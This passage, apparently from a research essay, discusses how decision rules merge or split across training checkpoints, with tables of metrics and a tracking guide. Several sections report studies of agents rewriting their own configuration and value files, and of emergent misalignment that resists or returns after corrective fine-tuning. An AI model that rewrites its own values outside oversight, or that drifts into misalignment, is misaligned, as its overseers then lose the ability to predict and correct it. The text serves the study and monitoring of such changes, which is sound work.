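A system that can edit its own instructions can change its behavior without waiting for its weights to change. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes agents that run on text files: skill files for what they can do, memory files for what has happened, and configuration files for their identity and values. If an agent came to see its habits as cases of one broader value, it could write that value into its configuration file, where it would be part of every later decision.

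*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) suggests how fast this can happen. Tallam changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive and had another model rate how decisive its answers to five risky business problems were. The rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0 as soon as the text changed. The agent then stored memories of users who rewarded speed. Restoring the original text while keeping those memories lowered the rating only to 5.4, so about 68% of the increase remained.

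This was a small test on one model, and Tallam didn't include an agent that kept the careful description throughout while storing memories of the same users. Such an agent might also have become more decisive, because its users wanted it to be. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an edit can change behaviour at once than that the edit itself has a lasting effect.

Tallam also points out that training often prevails over what an agent writes about itself. If the fairground model wrote "treat copies and predictors alike" in its instructions, it might follow that rule when the topic came up but still cut its prices from habit. Tallam expects the main danger to come from many small, reasonable edits that add up, rather than from a single abrupt one.

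### Jumps that the measure creates

Some scores jump even though the model's behavior changes gradually. If a model follows EDT in each of the ten stories independently and with the same probability, its chance of following EDT in all ten is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with EDT on a single problem | 0.80 | 0.95 |
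| Agreement on all ten | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Expected number of matching pairs, out of 45 | 30.6 | 40.7 |

A modest improvement on each problem multiplies the strictest score by more than five. Under the logistic equation with an advantage of 0.1, it would take only 16 steps.

The ten-story test can produce a jump too, because it counts the majority choice among eleven samples. If a model's chance of cooperating in a story rises from 30% to 70%, the chance that most of the eleven samples cooperate rises from 8% to 92%.

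In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models did so because of all-or-nothing scoring, and that smoother scores mostly showed steady progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a hidden score that rises evenly with the logarithm of a model's size. If a benchmark counts only scores above a threshold, its result jumps from 0 to 1 when the hidden score crosses that threshold.

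Later work has found jumps that this explanation doesn't cover:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked two continuous scores alongside accuracy on multiple-choice exams. All three began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random seeds. Their results fell into two separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error.
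- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among the cases where a change of metric doesn't remove the discontinuity.

The clusters across seeds could make a gradual change between model generations look sudden. Suppose the share of training runs that end with a single decision rule rises slowly as models get larger. A developer usually releases one run, which either has the rule or doesn't, so users may see a jump that depends partly on the seed.

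A continuous score can also jump misleadingly. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured five models after every training step as they learned to prefer one word to a near-synonym. The score jumped sharply on several sentences, even in runs where the network's stored representations of the words couldn't change. They traced the jumps to the last stage of the calculation, which turns internal scores into probabilities. With two options, moving one option's lead from −2 to +2 raises its probability from 12% to 88%. They tested only ten sentences and warn against applying the numbers elsewhere, but a model that must answer HOLD or SLASH goes through the same last stage.

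*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect real changes inside a model.

### Mergers that stop halfway or come undone

Habits may merge within one domain and stay separate elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's internal response to a test question differed from its average response to the fine-tuning questions. The more the two differed, the less misaligned the model became on that question, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 settings at the network layer where the relation was strongest. Changing the format of the same content, from advice to program code or the reverse, cut the effect by about half on average. If decision rules spread in a similar way, training on price wars might give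 a model one rule for trade and leave its answers about predictors mostly unchanged.

A model might also adopt a rule in words only. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents periodically reflect on their experience and may rewrite their own statements of values and moral boundaries. In a pilot, 27 of the 111 boundaries they added were about self-deception. *MicroVerse* warns that such a revision doesn't by itself show that an agent's actions have changed. The timing also depended on the designer, since setting a lower threshold for reflection made revisions come earlier and more often.

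Finally, later training can undo a merger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments on artificial data in which networks learned to work out answers from the context, then went back to answers stored in their weights as training continued. The loss was still falling when this happened, so better performance doesn't guarantee that a general procedure survives. The review also mentions "ungrokking", in which a network loses a general solution it had found, typically after further training on a smaller set of examples.

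Fine-tuning can reverse broad behaviour as well. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method that suppressed misalignment during one pass through the training data failed when training continued for longer. Rao and colleagues alternated training on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted a second round of risky ones, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the quick recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. A developer who finds that a decision rule has survived further training should therefore check that the result doesn't depend on a superficial feature such as answer length.

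### What to track across checkpoints

The most useful record is the raw rate of cooperation in each of the ten stories at both match rates, with and without written reasoning. Subtracting the cooperation rate at a 60% match rate from the cooperation rate at 95% gives a score for the effect of the match rate. The score is 1 in every story for a model that always follows EDT, and 0 for one that follows CDT or fixed habits. The number of matching pairs then distinguishes CDT from a mixture of habits. A developer should also record which theory the model names as correct, and how much it uses the same parts of its network for a named prisoner's dilemma and a price war.

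Saving checkpoints often is worthwhile even if the developer tests only a few at first. If the results from two of them differ sharply, the developer can test the checkpoints in between to find out whether the change was abrupt or only looked abrupt because the tests were too far apart.

| Pattern | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| Raw rates in different stories move together over many checkpoints | gradual consolidation |
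| Raw rates in most stories switch between neighbouring checkpoints | sudden consolidation during training |
| The all-ten score jumps while the raw rates move steadily | a jump that the measure created |
| Internal overlap rises while choices stay the same | possibly a shared procedure forming before it affects behaviour |
| Choices change after an edit to the instructions, with the same weights | a change of rule in one act |
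| Stories about copies match one another, and so do stories about predictors, but the two groups differ | possibly one rule per domain |
| The model names a different theory but chooses as before | a change in the stated rule only |
| Stories match after one round of training but not after the next | a merger that later training has undone |

One training run isn't enough to set a safe stopping point for the next. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the last checkpoint of Qwen3-235B without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one random seed and at step 12 with the other.
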